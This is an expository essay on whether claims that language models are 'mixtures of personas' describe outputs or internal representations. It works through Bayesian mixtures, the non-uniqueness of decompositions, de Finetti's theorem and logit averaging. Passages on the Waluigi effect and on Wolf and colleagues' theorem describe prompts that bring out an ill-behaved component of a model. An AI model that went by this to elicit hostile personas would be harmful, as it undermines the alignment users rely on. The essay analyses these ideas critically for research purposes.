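# Output-level mixtures and internal persona representations in language models: how to tell them apart

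## Next-token distributions, personas and what a mixture means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It can continue a text in the manner of a polite clerk, a rude stranger on a forum or the villain of a film script. Researchers call such a character a persona, meaning a pattern of traits, beliefs and style that determines how a speaker would continue many different texts. Many researchers describe the model as a mixture of personas, or as holding a probability distribution over personas. This description may be about the model's output or the computation that produces it, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

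### From next tokens to whole texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and the like. Formally, as Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines it, a language model is simply a conditional distribution: for any context, meaning the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

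P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 as the first token of a reply. After "No", it gives a comma a probability of 0.5, and after the comma, it gives "sorry" a probability of 0.1. The probability that the reply opens with "No, sorry" is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and repeats.

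The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of mostly human text. At each position, the training procedure calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and it adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 in 100 replies to some opening are polite and 30 are rude, the best prediction gives polite replies a probability of 0.7 and rude ones 0.3. The output then looks like a blend of two kinds of author because the data are a blend, whatever method the network uses to produce it.

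Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, developers further adjust its parameters using dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. The result is still a distribution over next tokens, but it no longer estimates how people write. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on human dialogue, using base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and their post-trained versions. The base models assigned about the same probability per token to human replies as to their own samples. The post-trained versions assigned far higher probability to their own replies than to the human ones.

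A language model turns its context into next-token probabilities by computing activations, which are long lists of numbers produced at each layer for each token. The final activations are converted into probabilities. Activations change with the text, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Researchers can record activations and train a probe, a simple and often linear model, to read some quantity from them. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations as it generates text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) identifies a direction in the activation space of several models that captures how far the model is operating as its usual Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to identify as something else.

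### Two authors and one rude sentence

In a hypothetical collection of texts, a polite author wrote 80% of the texts and a rude author wrote the other 20%. Each text has a single author. Any given sentence is rude with probability 0.02 if the polite author wrote it and 0.5 if the rude author did. Given the author, the sentences are independent.

The distribution of texts in this collection is a mixture, a distribution written as a weighted average of other distributions:

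P(text) = 0.8 × P(text | polite author) + 0.2 × P(text | rude author)

The two distributions on the right are the components, and 0.8 and 0.2 are their weights. (Here "weights" always means the weights of a mixture, not a network's parameters.) The chance that a text opens with a rude sentence is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116.

Now suppose the first sentence of a text is rude. Under Bayes' rule, each author's new probability is their old weight times the probability they gave to the sentence, divided by the sum of these products over all authors. For the rude author this is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.116, or about 0.86. This updated probability is called the posterior, or the persona posterior when the components are personas.

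| What the reader has seen | Probability of the rude author | Chance that the next sentence is rude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.116 |
| One rude sentence | 0.86 | 0.434 |
| One polite sentence | 0.11 | 0.074 |

The right-hand column follows from the middle one. To predict the next sentence, the reader averages the two authors' predictions, using the posterior as the weights:

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next | text so far, author)

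Kang and colleagues apply this formula to human dialogue. They replace the sum over two authors with an integral over every state a speaker might be in, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

A rude sentence moves the posterior much further than a polite one does. The difference is clearest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the total. A rude sentence adds about 3.2 to the log-odds of the rude author and a polite one subtracts about 0.67, so it takes five polite sentences to undo one rude one. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an essay on why chatbots turn hostile, bases part of its argument on this asymmetry, claiming that a rude reply permanently eliminates the polite character whereas a polite reply leaves the rude character possible. The arithmetic supports the asymmetry but not, in general, the permanence.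 A component is permanently eliminated only if it gave the observed sentence a probability of exactly zero, and the polite author here has a 0.02 probability of writing a rude sentence.

The example assumes that one author writes each entire text, which makes it a sequence-level mixture. Suppose instead that the author were chosen again before every sentence, with the same 80 to 20 odds. Sentences would still be rude 11.6% of the time, so the overall rate of rude sentences cannot distinguish the two arrangements. But the share of texts that open with two rude sentences would fall from 5.0% to 1.3%, because a rude first sentence would no longer help predict whether the next is rude.

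### How the talk of characters arose

Andreas argued in 2022 that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context when predicting the next word, and that these inferred states then cause what the model writes. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of the model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. Different simulacra appear depending on the prompt, while the simulator stays the same.

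In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted both terms and janus's idea of a superposition of simulacra. They explained the superposition as a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. If a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well.

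*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gave the idea its current name and extended it to post-training. It proposes that post-training elicits and refines the Assistant, one of the characters learned in pretraining. In the paper's formal version, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and post-training examples act as evidence that updates it to a posterior over versions of the Assistant.

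### Outputs or internals

These works share a vocabulary but do not all make the same claim. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no stance on whether simulacra are represented inside the model; they use superposition to describe behaviour. Nardo likewise leaves open whether simulacra literally exist. Andreas does make a claim about the model's internals, since a state that causes the output has to be somewhere in the network. Marks and colleagues write that a pretrained model "implicitly" maintains a distribution over hypotheses about the author, and their claim depends heavily on what "implicitly" means.

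Kang and colleagues show how easy it is to move from a claim about a model's outputs to one about its internal representations. They reason that human text is a mixture because it has many authors, and that a well-trained base model will approximate that mixture. Within a paragraph they adopt Andreas's view that the model maintains internal representations of a speaker's hidden state. That view may well be true, but it does not follow from the mixture formula, and their comparisons of likelihood and diversity cover only the models' outputs.

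Two small programs both predict the next sentence in the collection of polite and rude texts. The first stores a probability for the rude author, updates it by Bayes' rule after each sentence and uses it to compute the prediction. The second is a table that lists, for every possible opening, only the chance that the next sentence is rude (0.116, 0.434, 0.074 and so on). The two programs give identical predictions for every text, and the mixture formula is equally true of both. But only the first has an internal persona posterior, a state that tracks the posterior and is used to produce the output. An engineer could set the rude author's probability to zero in the first program and get polite text from then on, but would have to rewrite the table's rows to get the same result from the second.

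Real networks are too large to be tables of this sort, which is one reason to expect some internal summary of the author. Andreas checked for one in a toy case, an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article had one author. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote what. In its outputs, the network matched the mixture's prediction, as the articles it generated divided almost evenly among the three types.

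He also used a linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token, and it identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average activations of articles by the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The probe's accuracy is about as high as possible. If the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then an author who believes everything will look like one of the others after five propositions in one case out of sixteen, and even an ideal observer will be right only 97.9% of the time. So the network encoded which author was most probable and used something closely tied to that information. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the network also encoded the probabilities, so that its activations differed between doubtful and clear cases.

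A large model's output can take on a persona while some of its internal representations barely change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) took models playing historical figures and applied probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. Prompts, in-context examples and persona fine-tuning all reliably produced the figure in the output without much change in the internal representation of truth. Training on a character did begin to shift that representation, most clearly in larger models. These results cover only the representation of truth, so the models may represent the persona elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examines how one small Gemma model composes its Assistant and its role-played characters, describes research on the internal representation of personas as still limited.

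Someone who says "the model is 20% villain" may have sampled a hundred replies and counted twenty nasty ones. That frequency can differ from the villain's weight in a mixture. In the example above, the rude author had a weight of 20%, but only 11.6% of opening sentences were rude. A listener may instead picture a villain inside the network and look for an internal variable set to 0.2. As a claim about outputs, the sentence means that a mixture with a villain at weight 0.2 reproduces the model's text, which is always true of many other mixtures too. If the claim is about the network, some internal state must have the value 0.2 for the villain, change with the evidence in the text, and affect what the model writes when someone alters it.

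## Why any output distribution can be written as a mixture of characters

One can always subtract some amount of a chosen character's distribution from a model's output distribution and rescale what is left into a proper probability distribution. The output is then a mixture of that character and the remainder. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and applies to every language model, including one with random parameters.

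### Subtracting a character

Let P be the model's distribution over whole texts, up to some maximum length. Let Q be the distribution of texts from any character at all, say a villain, and let a be a weight below 1. The only requirement is that aQ(x) ≤ P(x) for every text x, so that the villain's share of a text never exceeds the probability the model gives to it. The remainder is

R(x) = (P(x) − aQ(x)) / (1 − a)

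R is never negative, because aQ(x) never exceeds P(x). Over all texts, P adds up to 1 and aQ adds up to a, so the numerator adds up to 1 − a and R adds up to 1. R is therefore a probability distribution, and rearranging its definition gives

P(x) = aQ(x) + (1 − a)R(x)

Suppose a model answers some request with one of four replies.

| Reply | Model | Villain | Remainder if the villain's weight is 0.10 | Remainder if it is 0.05 |
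|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, gladly" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.556 | 0.526 |
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.322 | 0.311 |
| "No" | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.137 |
| "No, go away" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.026 |

This model's output distribution can be written as a mixture with a weight of 0.10 on the villain, or with a weight of 0.05 and a slightly nastier remainder. The weight cannot exceed 0.10, because at that weight the villain already accounts for every "No, go away". In general, a character's largest possible weight is the smallest value of P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the model's probability of output x and Q(x) is the character's. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) credits this result to Blanchard and colleagues. A milder villain, who says "No" three times in four and "No, go away" otherwise, could have a weight of up to 0.20.

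This problem is well known in statistics. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes a version in which someone must estimate one component's share of a mixture, given samples from the mixture and from that component. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) states that such proportions are generally not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data can determine a single value. That requires a further assumption. For example, assuming that the remainder contains no villain would give a share of 0.10 here.

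Standard language models give every token a probability above zero, so every text up to the maximum length has a positive probability, and every character, however strange, can have a positive weight in the mixture. The claim "there is a villain somewhere in the mixture" is therefore true of every such model, though the villain's weight may be tiny. For example, the weight of a character who always recites one particular text of 100 tokens can be at most the probability of that text, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half.

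Two extreme mixtures reproduce the model's output perfectly. One has a single character with weight 1, who is the whole model. The other has a character for every possible text, who always writes that text and whose weight is the probability the model gives it. Neither shows how a speaker would carry over from one text to another, which is the reason for talking about personas.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) rely on a decomposition of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They reason that because a model assigns probabilities according to the statistics of its training text, it can be written as a mixture, for example of the sources of that text. Some mixture exists even without this premise, but a mixture whose components match the real sources requires it. They then combine the components into two, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. Their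 main theorem states that a suitable prompt can bring out the ill-behaved component however small its weight. The split alone does not imply this, so they also assume that the ill-behaved component behaves badly enough on average and stays distinguishable from the other as the text grows longer.

### Why the weights follow Bayes' rule

As a text grows, the weights in any such mixture change exactly as a posterior would. Let h be the opening of a text, and let P(h), Q(h) and R(h) be the probabilities that a text from each distribution begins with h. Then

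P(next | h) = [aQ(h, next) + (1 − a)R(h, next)] / P(h) = w(h) × Q(next | h) + (1 − w(h)) × R(next | h)

where w(h) = aQ(h)/P(h). This is Bayes' rule for the villain's probability after reading h. The derivation uses only the definition of conditional probability, and no step mentions a network.

In the example, the model's first word is "No" with probability 0.20, and the villain's is "No" with probability 0.90. If the villain's weight starts at 0.10, it rises to 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 0.45 after "No". If it starts at 0.05, it rises to 0.225. Either way the chance that the reply continues with "go away" is 0.25:

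- Starting at 0.10: 0.45 × 0.556 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.25
- Starting at 0.05: 0.225 × 0.556 + 0.775 × 0.161 = 0.25

The weights would have changed in the same way if an engineer had typed the model's four probabilities into a file with no villain in mind. So a report that a rude prompt raised the weight of a rude persona, just as Bayes' rule requires, isn't evidence of anything inside the model unless the researchers measured the weight by some method other than the formula.

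Wolf and colleagues use the same equation to explain why prompts can be so powerful. A prompt that is much more probable under the ill-behaved component than under the other shifts most of the weight to that component. They point out that the mixture has to be over the probabilities of whole sequences. If someone instead fitted a new mixture to the replies after each prompt, with new components every time, the weights would not have to follow Bayes' rule.

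The villain's expected weight after the next word also equals its current weight when the model writes the text itself. After the first word, the weight is 0.45 with probability 0.20 and 0.0125 with probability 0.80, which averages to the original 0.10. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property at every step a martingale. The property may seem meaningful, but the weights of every sequence-level mixture have it when the model writes the text.

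This was a problem for Cleo Nardo's argument, in the essay on the Waluigi effect, that a chatbot tends to slide into a hostile character and stay there. Nardo later called the original argument "sloppy", because with exact Bayesian updating and an unlimited context the hostile character's weight does not tend to grow. The revised argument depends on the context being limited. Deleting old tokens to make room for new ones also removes the evidence in them, which favours characters that reveal themselves in a short stretch of text.

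### Two coins and infinitely many pairs of characters

So far only the villain's weight has varied, but the characters themselves can vary too. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and then tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41.

Two different characters, Mostly-A and Mostly-B, each pick a coin and then keep tossing it. Mostly-A picks coin A 80% of the time and coin B 20% of the time, and Mostly-B does the reverse. If each character has a weight of one half, coin A is still picked half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Every sequence of heads and tails therefore has the same probability as before.

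The posteriors differ. Coin A gives two heads a probability of 0.81 and coin B gives them 0.01, so after two heads their weights are 0.988 and 0.012. Mostly-A gives two heads 0.65 and Mostly-B 0.17, so their weights are 0.793 and 0.207.

| Pair of characters | First character's weight at the start | After two heads | After ten heads | Chance of heads after two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A and coin B | 0.5 | 0.988 | above 0.999 | 0.890 |
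| Mostly-A and Mostly-B (80/20) | 0.5 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Two identical 50/50 blends | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.890 |

Ten heads in a row are enough to tell which character in the first pair is producing the tosses, but no run of heads is long enough to do this for the second pair. Mostly-A produces long runs of heads only four times as often as Mostly-B, so its weight cannot exceed 0.8. Blends other than 80/20 would put the first character's weight after two heads anywhere between 0.5 and 0.988, with no change in the output.

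The coin has to be chosen once per sequence and kept for every toss, just as each polite or rude text had a single author. If each blend were replaced by a single coin with the blended probability of heads, 0.74 for one and 0.26 for the other, an equal mixture of the two would give two heads 31% of the time instead of 41%.

Once the characters are fixed, the weights may well be unique. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017), which deals with recovering pure distributions from blends, notes that the weights are unique when the components are linearly independent, meaning that no component is a weighted sum of the others. Coins A and B satisfy this condition, and so do Mostly-A and Mostly-B. The outputs determine the weights for either pair but give no reason to prefer one pair to the other. A probe on a network's activations would not give a reason on its own either, since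 each pair's weights are a simple linear function of the other's (0.793 = 0.8 × 0.988 + 0.2 × 0.012).

Bayes' rule applies automatically to text in the context, but post-training changes the model's parameters. When Marks and colleagues describe post-training as evidence that updates a distribution over personas, they are relating the output distribution before training to the one after. For a given set of characters, this description could be false. In the coin example, the first two tosses match 82% of the time however coins A and B are weighted. If training lowered that figure to 50%, it must have done something other than reweight the two coins. But if there is one character for each possible text, any change is a reweighting.

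### A counter that behaves like a posterior

Even if everyone agreed on the characters, we could not tell from the output whether the model computes with them, as the two programs for polite and rude text showed. The simpler of those programs was just a table. A harder case is a program that predicts tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After k heads in n tosses, it assigns a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) to heads on the next toss. That probability is 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 if the first toss is heads, and 3/4 if the first two are.

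The simplest way to do this is with a counter. The program stores k and n, adds to them after each toss and divides.

Another program could get there by averaging over every possible coin. It starts with all biases θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It multiplies the weight of each bias by θ for every head and by 1 − θ for every tail, and predicts the average bias under the new weights:

∫θᵏ⁺¹(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k+1)/(n+2)

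After two heads the integrals are 1/4 and 1/3, and their ratio is 3/4.

A jar starts with one ticket marked heads and one marked tails. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket at random, announces it, and puts it back with another of the same kind. After k heads in n draws, k+1 of the n+2 tickets are marked heads. The announcements have exactly the same distribution as the other two programs' predictions, even though there is no coin and nothing has a fixed bias.

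In one sense, the counter contains the posterior over biases, because each setting of k and n corresponds to exactly one posterior. Someone who knows the formula can calculate any property of the posterior from these two numbers. After two heads, for example, the probability that the bias exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. The counter is also used to make the prediction, since changing k changes the prediction.

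Any program that makes these predictions needs access to some of this information. The prediction is 1/2 before any toss, and 1/2 again after one head and one tail. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 2/3 in the first case but only to 3/5 in the second. A program that stored only its latest prediction could not distinguish the two cases, so its prediction after that head would be wrong in at least one of them. The program must store the counts or something equivalent, or be able to reread the whole sequence, as a language model can for any text still in its context.

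But the counter corresponds to other posteriors just as well, so it gives no reason to treat the individual biases as the real characters. Suppose there are only two characters, a coin that favours heads and a coin that favours tails, each covering half of the biases. After two heads, the first has a weight of 0.875, which k and n also determine.

The programs also differ in the changes they allow. An engineer can remove every coin that favours tails from the averaging program by setting the weights of those biases to zero. Its prediction for heads then never falls below 0.5, however many tails turn up. No setting of the two counters in the counting program does this, because (k+1)/(n+2) always approaches zero in a long enough run of tails, so the engineer would have to replace the formula. The counting program holds the information in the posterior, but not as a distribution over coins.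 That is enough to work out how far the evidence has moved the prediction, but not to find one character and delete it.

Some language systems really do have separate characters as parts. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) describes one that simulates the varied opinions of a population. It has a list of K persona prompts, each describing a subgroup, and a learned set of weights that depends on the input. The probability of a response is the weighted sum

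p(y | x) = Σ πₖ × p(y | gₖ, x)

where gₖ is the k-th persona prompt and πₖ is its weight. The formula has the same form as the decomposition of the four-reply model, but here a reader of the code can point to each term. If someone then trained a single network to copy the system's responses, the formula would still describe the copy's output, while the list of personas might have no counterpart inside it.

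### Nardo's preferred-decomposition problem

Cleo Nardo raised the non-uniqueness problem for language models in March 2023, in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, as an objection to simulator theory. This theory, which originated with janus, holds that a model simulates the processes that could have produced its text. Nardo formalizes it as a set of text-generating processes, a good model of each one, and a prior distribution over them that is updated on the context by Bayes' rule. Nardo calls the processes "premises" and reserves "simulacra" for characters, because one process can contain several characters, as in a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero.

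Nardo then observes that every model fits this description for some choice of processes. At the two extremes, the choice is a single process or one process per text. Nardo concludes that the theory is "ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary". It is ill-defined if it does not specify the decomposition, trivial if any decomposition will do, and arbitrary if its supporters simply pick one.

Nardo gives the example of a prompt that announces the results of 100 coin tosses. The model assigns the same small probability to every possible sequence except two, which get more. A person would naturally describe this as a coin that is probably fair but might be biased in one of two ways. The same distribution could also come from one odd coin that is fair about 90% of the time, or from 2¹⁰⁰ separate processes that each print a single sequence.

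One pragmatic response is that the best decomposition is the one that most helps people predict and control the model. On this view, saying that a model is simulating Caesar and Cicero means recommending that people ask a historian of the late Roman Republic what the model will write next. Nardo agrees that the historian would help but denies that this is what the theory means. Nardo expects trained models to have some objective structure that most possible models lack, and expects that structure to single out a decomposition.

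The model for this hope is quantum mechanics. Physicists can write the same quantum state as a superposition, or sum, of other states in many ways. For example, an electron whose spin definitely points right is also an equal superposition of spin up and spin down. The state alone doesn't determine which set of alternatives people observe. Physicists call this the preferred-basis problem. It is most pressing in the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, which has no collapse at measurement to pick out one set. Many physicists answer it with decoherence, in which a system's surroundings rapidly suppress interference between some alternatives but not others.

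It is unclear what would play that role in a language model. The weights of a mixture are ordinary probabilities that never cancel, so there is no interference to suppress. Nardo planned to use the fact that the weights are approximately martingales, but with unlimited context the weights of every decomposition are exactly martingales, so this property cannot be used to choose between them. A limited context might disturb the property more for some decompositions than for others, but Nardo did not work out whether this would help.

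Nardo left the solutions for a later article, announced as "Open Problems in GPT Simulator Theory", which does not appear to have been published. The LessWrong forum's index of posts on *Simulator Theory*, with entries up to June 2026, lists four posts by Nardo, none with that title. The index would not include an article published elsewhere or without the forum's tag.

### Two objections and a criterion

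Nardo published *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* four days before the *Remarks*, and in the discussion below it separated two objections to simulator theory. The first is that the model may not have the structure the theory describes. Nardo regards this as a technical question whose answer could differ between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The second is that even if the model has that structure, this may not justify saying it simulates the characters.

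The decomposition proof changes the first objection, because every model has "the structure" if that means only that the output is a weighted sum with Bayesian weights. The technical question is substantive only once someone restricts which characters are allowed. A commenter made much the same complaint, asking whether Nardo was claiming anything more than that a distribution can be factorised, and if so, whether the claim was about the network's internals, the true distribution of text or the process that generates the text.

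Nardo addresses the second objection with a criterion based on reducing one task to another. One task reduces to another if any machine that does the second can be combined with a further machine that uses it to do the first, with few extra resources. Nardo argues that if two tasks reduce to each other, there is no point asking which one a machine is "really" doing. In one version of the criterion, the resources are computational, such as time and memory. In the other, which Nardo prefers, they are physical, such as energy, hardware and money.

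In the case of the coin programs, anyone with the counter's prediction and the number of tosses can calculate k, and from that the whole posterior over biases. Anyone with the posterior can average over it to get the prediction. Both steps take little computation, so by Nardo's criterion it makes no sense to ask whether the program is really weighing up coins or merely counting. It also makes no sense to ask whether a program is weighing coins A and B or Mostly-A and Mostly-B, because each pair's weights convert easily into the other's. The criterion therefore implies that the preferred-decomposition problem does not arise in cases like this one.

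For a large language model, we can compute the output from the characters' predictions and weights, but we may not be able to recover one character's predictions from the output. That requires a prompt that isolates the character, and such a prompt may not exist.

Nardo's *Remarks* gives a second, more permissive reason for accepting simulacra as real. Under a principle that the physicist David Wallace uses and names after the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a pattern counts as real to the extent that theories which include it explain and predict well. Nardo applies the principle only if the model has the right structure, so it does not answer the first objection either. The success of persona talk also has other possible explanations. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views. Realism holds that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationism that it simulates the persona,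 and fictionalism that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism about the Assistant, arguing that this view explains the same data with fewer difficulties.

Several readers replied to Nardo's criterion that internals matter as well as outputs. One pointed out that a short script can print a scream whenever someone presses a button, and few people would conclude that it feels pain. Another objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly, and gave the example of a game engine. Its rendering looks like a simulation of light in typical scenes, but it uses shortcuts that have no counterpart in the physics, so someone who treats it as a true simulation will make bad predictions about a room full of mirrors and coloured glass. Similarly, a network could match a mixture of personas on ordinary text but use a different method, and the match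 may then break down on unusual prompts or when someone alters the network itself.

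## How to state a persona-mixture claim that could turn out false

The decomposition proof works because it places no restrictions on the second character, which is defined as whatever the villain's predictions leave unexplained. A claim about personas can be false only if it limits this freedom. It has to specify which characters are in the mixture, how their predictions combine, how long a text stays with one character, and whether anything inside the network is supposed to correspond to the mixture weights.

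### Choosing the characters first

Suppose someone claims that the four-reply model from the previous section is a mixture of the villain and a helper, and writes down both characters before seeing the model's replies.

| Reply | Villain | Helper | 10% villain, 90% helper | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, gladly" | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.15 |
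| "No, go away" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Only the villain says "No, go away", so the villain's weight must be 0.10. The mixture then gives "No" a probability of 0.085, but the model gives it 0.15. No weight fits all four replies, so the claim is false. When the remainder was free, the same villain fitted perfectly at any weight up to 0.10.

No short list of characters will match a real model exactly, so a practical claim also needs a simpler description to compare against, such as a single average character. The list should predict new outputs better than that description does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) runs a test of this form on beliefs. Its statistical model assumes that one hidden belief about each case drives a language model's responses to several instructions. The researchers estimated the general parameters on a training set. For each new case, they inferred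 the belief from the responses to some instructions and used it to predict the response to another. A persona version would infer the character from some replies and use it to predict the rest.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) lists its personas in advance, as supplied by a language model. The hidden variable is which persona a user belongs to. After the user answers a few questions, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the personas, which predicts the user's answers to questions not yet asked. The mixture describes users, and its predictions about their answers can be wrong.

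Researchers who make the training data themselves can know the components exactly, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the characters behind the text of the internet. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions to resource-planning puzzles. Half the solutions came from breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper, and half from depth-first search, which follows one line of options to its end before trying another. The input didn't indicate which method to use. A model with 4 billion parameters made eight attempts at each of 200 puzzles, and on 94.5% of the puzzles it produced at least one correct solution by each method.

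### De Finetti's theorem

A claim can also restrict the kind of character without naming any. The classic result of this sort is de Finetti's theorem, which concerns exchangeable sequences, those whose probability doesn't depend on their order. Tosses of a coin picked at random are exchangeable, because heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads.

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) states the theorem in full. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent draws, meaning that one distribution is picked at random and every item is then drawn independently from it. The mixing distribution, which gives the probability of picking each distribution, is unique. In any one sequence, the observed frequencies converge to those of the distribution that was picked.

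The theorem settles whether the components are coins A and B or the blended characters Mostly-A and Mostly-B. Mostly-A picks a coin and keeps it, so its tosses are not independent. Its first toss is heads with probability 0.74, but after one head the next is heads with probability 0.88, because the first head is evidence that it picked coin A. If components must produce independent draws, Mostly-A is not admissible, and the only correct answer is an equal mixture of biases 0.9 and 0.1. Long sequences show this, since the share of heads settles near 0.9 or 0.1 and never near 0.74.

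Researchers can recover the mixing distribution from a trained network's output, without using its activations. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on artificial sequences. For each training sequence, a program drew a hidden process from a known prior and then drew the sequence from that process. The researchers had a trained network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols each, with no prompt. They treated the symbol frequencies in each sequence as one sample of the hidden process and compared these samples with the known prior.

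The uniqueness of the mixing distribution does not determine how a program produces the sequence. The jar of tickets contains no coin, yet it also has a unique mixing distribution, in which all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) interprets the limit of the one-step predictions as a "latent parameter" and describes generating a sequence forward as equivalent to Bayesian inference about that parameter. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) likewise treats the predictions of a model that generates one item at a time as predictions averaged over a posterior. Both descriptions also fit the program that only counts heads and divides.

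The theorem also requires that the sequence could go on forever. Suppose a jar holds one ticket marked heads and one marked tails, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability one half, so the pair is exchangeable. But no mixture of coins can produce it, because two tosses of a coin with bias θ match with probability θ² + (1−θ)², which is at least one half, and the two tickets never match.

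For language, the larger difficulty is that word order matters. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but have different probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to text word by word. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) reviews several versions that allow limited kinds of order, including one for Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) explains that a sequence is a mixture of Markov chains if it keeps returning to where it started and its probability depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol. However, a Markov chain that chooses each word using only the previous word is a very poor model of a speaker.

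Larger units are more promising. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) defines a persona by its distribution over first-person statements and treats the statements in a prompt as samples from that distribution. If the statements are interchangeable, shuffling them should not change what the model writes next. Anyone can test this prediction before relying on the theorem, and it may well be false, since a language model can respond to the order of a list as well as its contents.

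### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

A network's final layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Two characters can therefore combine in at least two ways. One is to average their probabilities, which gives a mixture. Another is to average their logits and then convert the result to probabilities.

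Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.9 under one character and 0.001 under the other. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives (0.9 + 0.001) / 2, or about 0.45. With two tokens, averaging the logits is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, which are 2.20 and −6.91. Their average is −2.35, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.087.

The gap widens as the text goes on. Suppose each character's token probabilities stay the same at every step. In the mixture, seeing the first token once raises the weight of the character who favours it to 0.999, so the chance of seeing it again is 0.90. If the logits are averaged with fixed weights, the chance stays at 0.087. The token appears twice in a row about 41% of the time in the mixture and 0.75% of the time with averaged logits.

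With three possible replies, averaging logits can make a compromise reply more likely than either character does. Suppose one character answers "Yes" with probability 0.599, "Maybe" with 0.4 and "No" with 0.001, and the other has the figures for "Yes" and "No" reversed. Any mixture of the two gives "Maybe" a probability of 0.4, as each character does. Averaging their logits gives it 0.89, because each character gives the other's most likely reply a probability near zero. A mixture can't give a reply a higher probability than all of its components do, so a result like 0.89 would refute the claim that the model's output is a mixture of these two characters.

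In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo writes that the model's logits are a linear interpolation of the characters' logits, but the essay's argument requires a mixture of probabilities. Nardo reasons that any behaviour likely for the hostile character is somewhat likely for the chatbot, so the chatbot will sooner or later show it, and the well-behaved character will then vanish. In an equal mixture of probabilities, something the hostile character does with probability 0.9 has a probability of at least 0.45. If the logits are averaged instead, the well-behaved character can nearly rule the behaviour out. If that character would do it one time in a million, the chatbot does it about 0.3% of the time. And if the weights are fixed, the well-behaved character doesn't vanish after the chatbot shows the behaviour.

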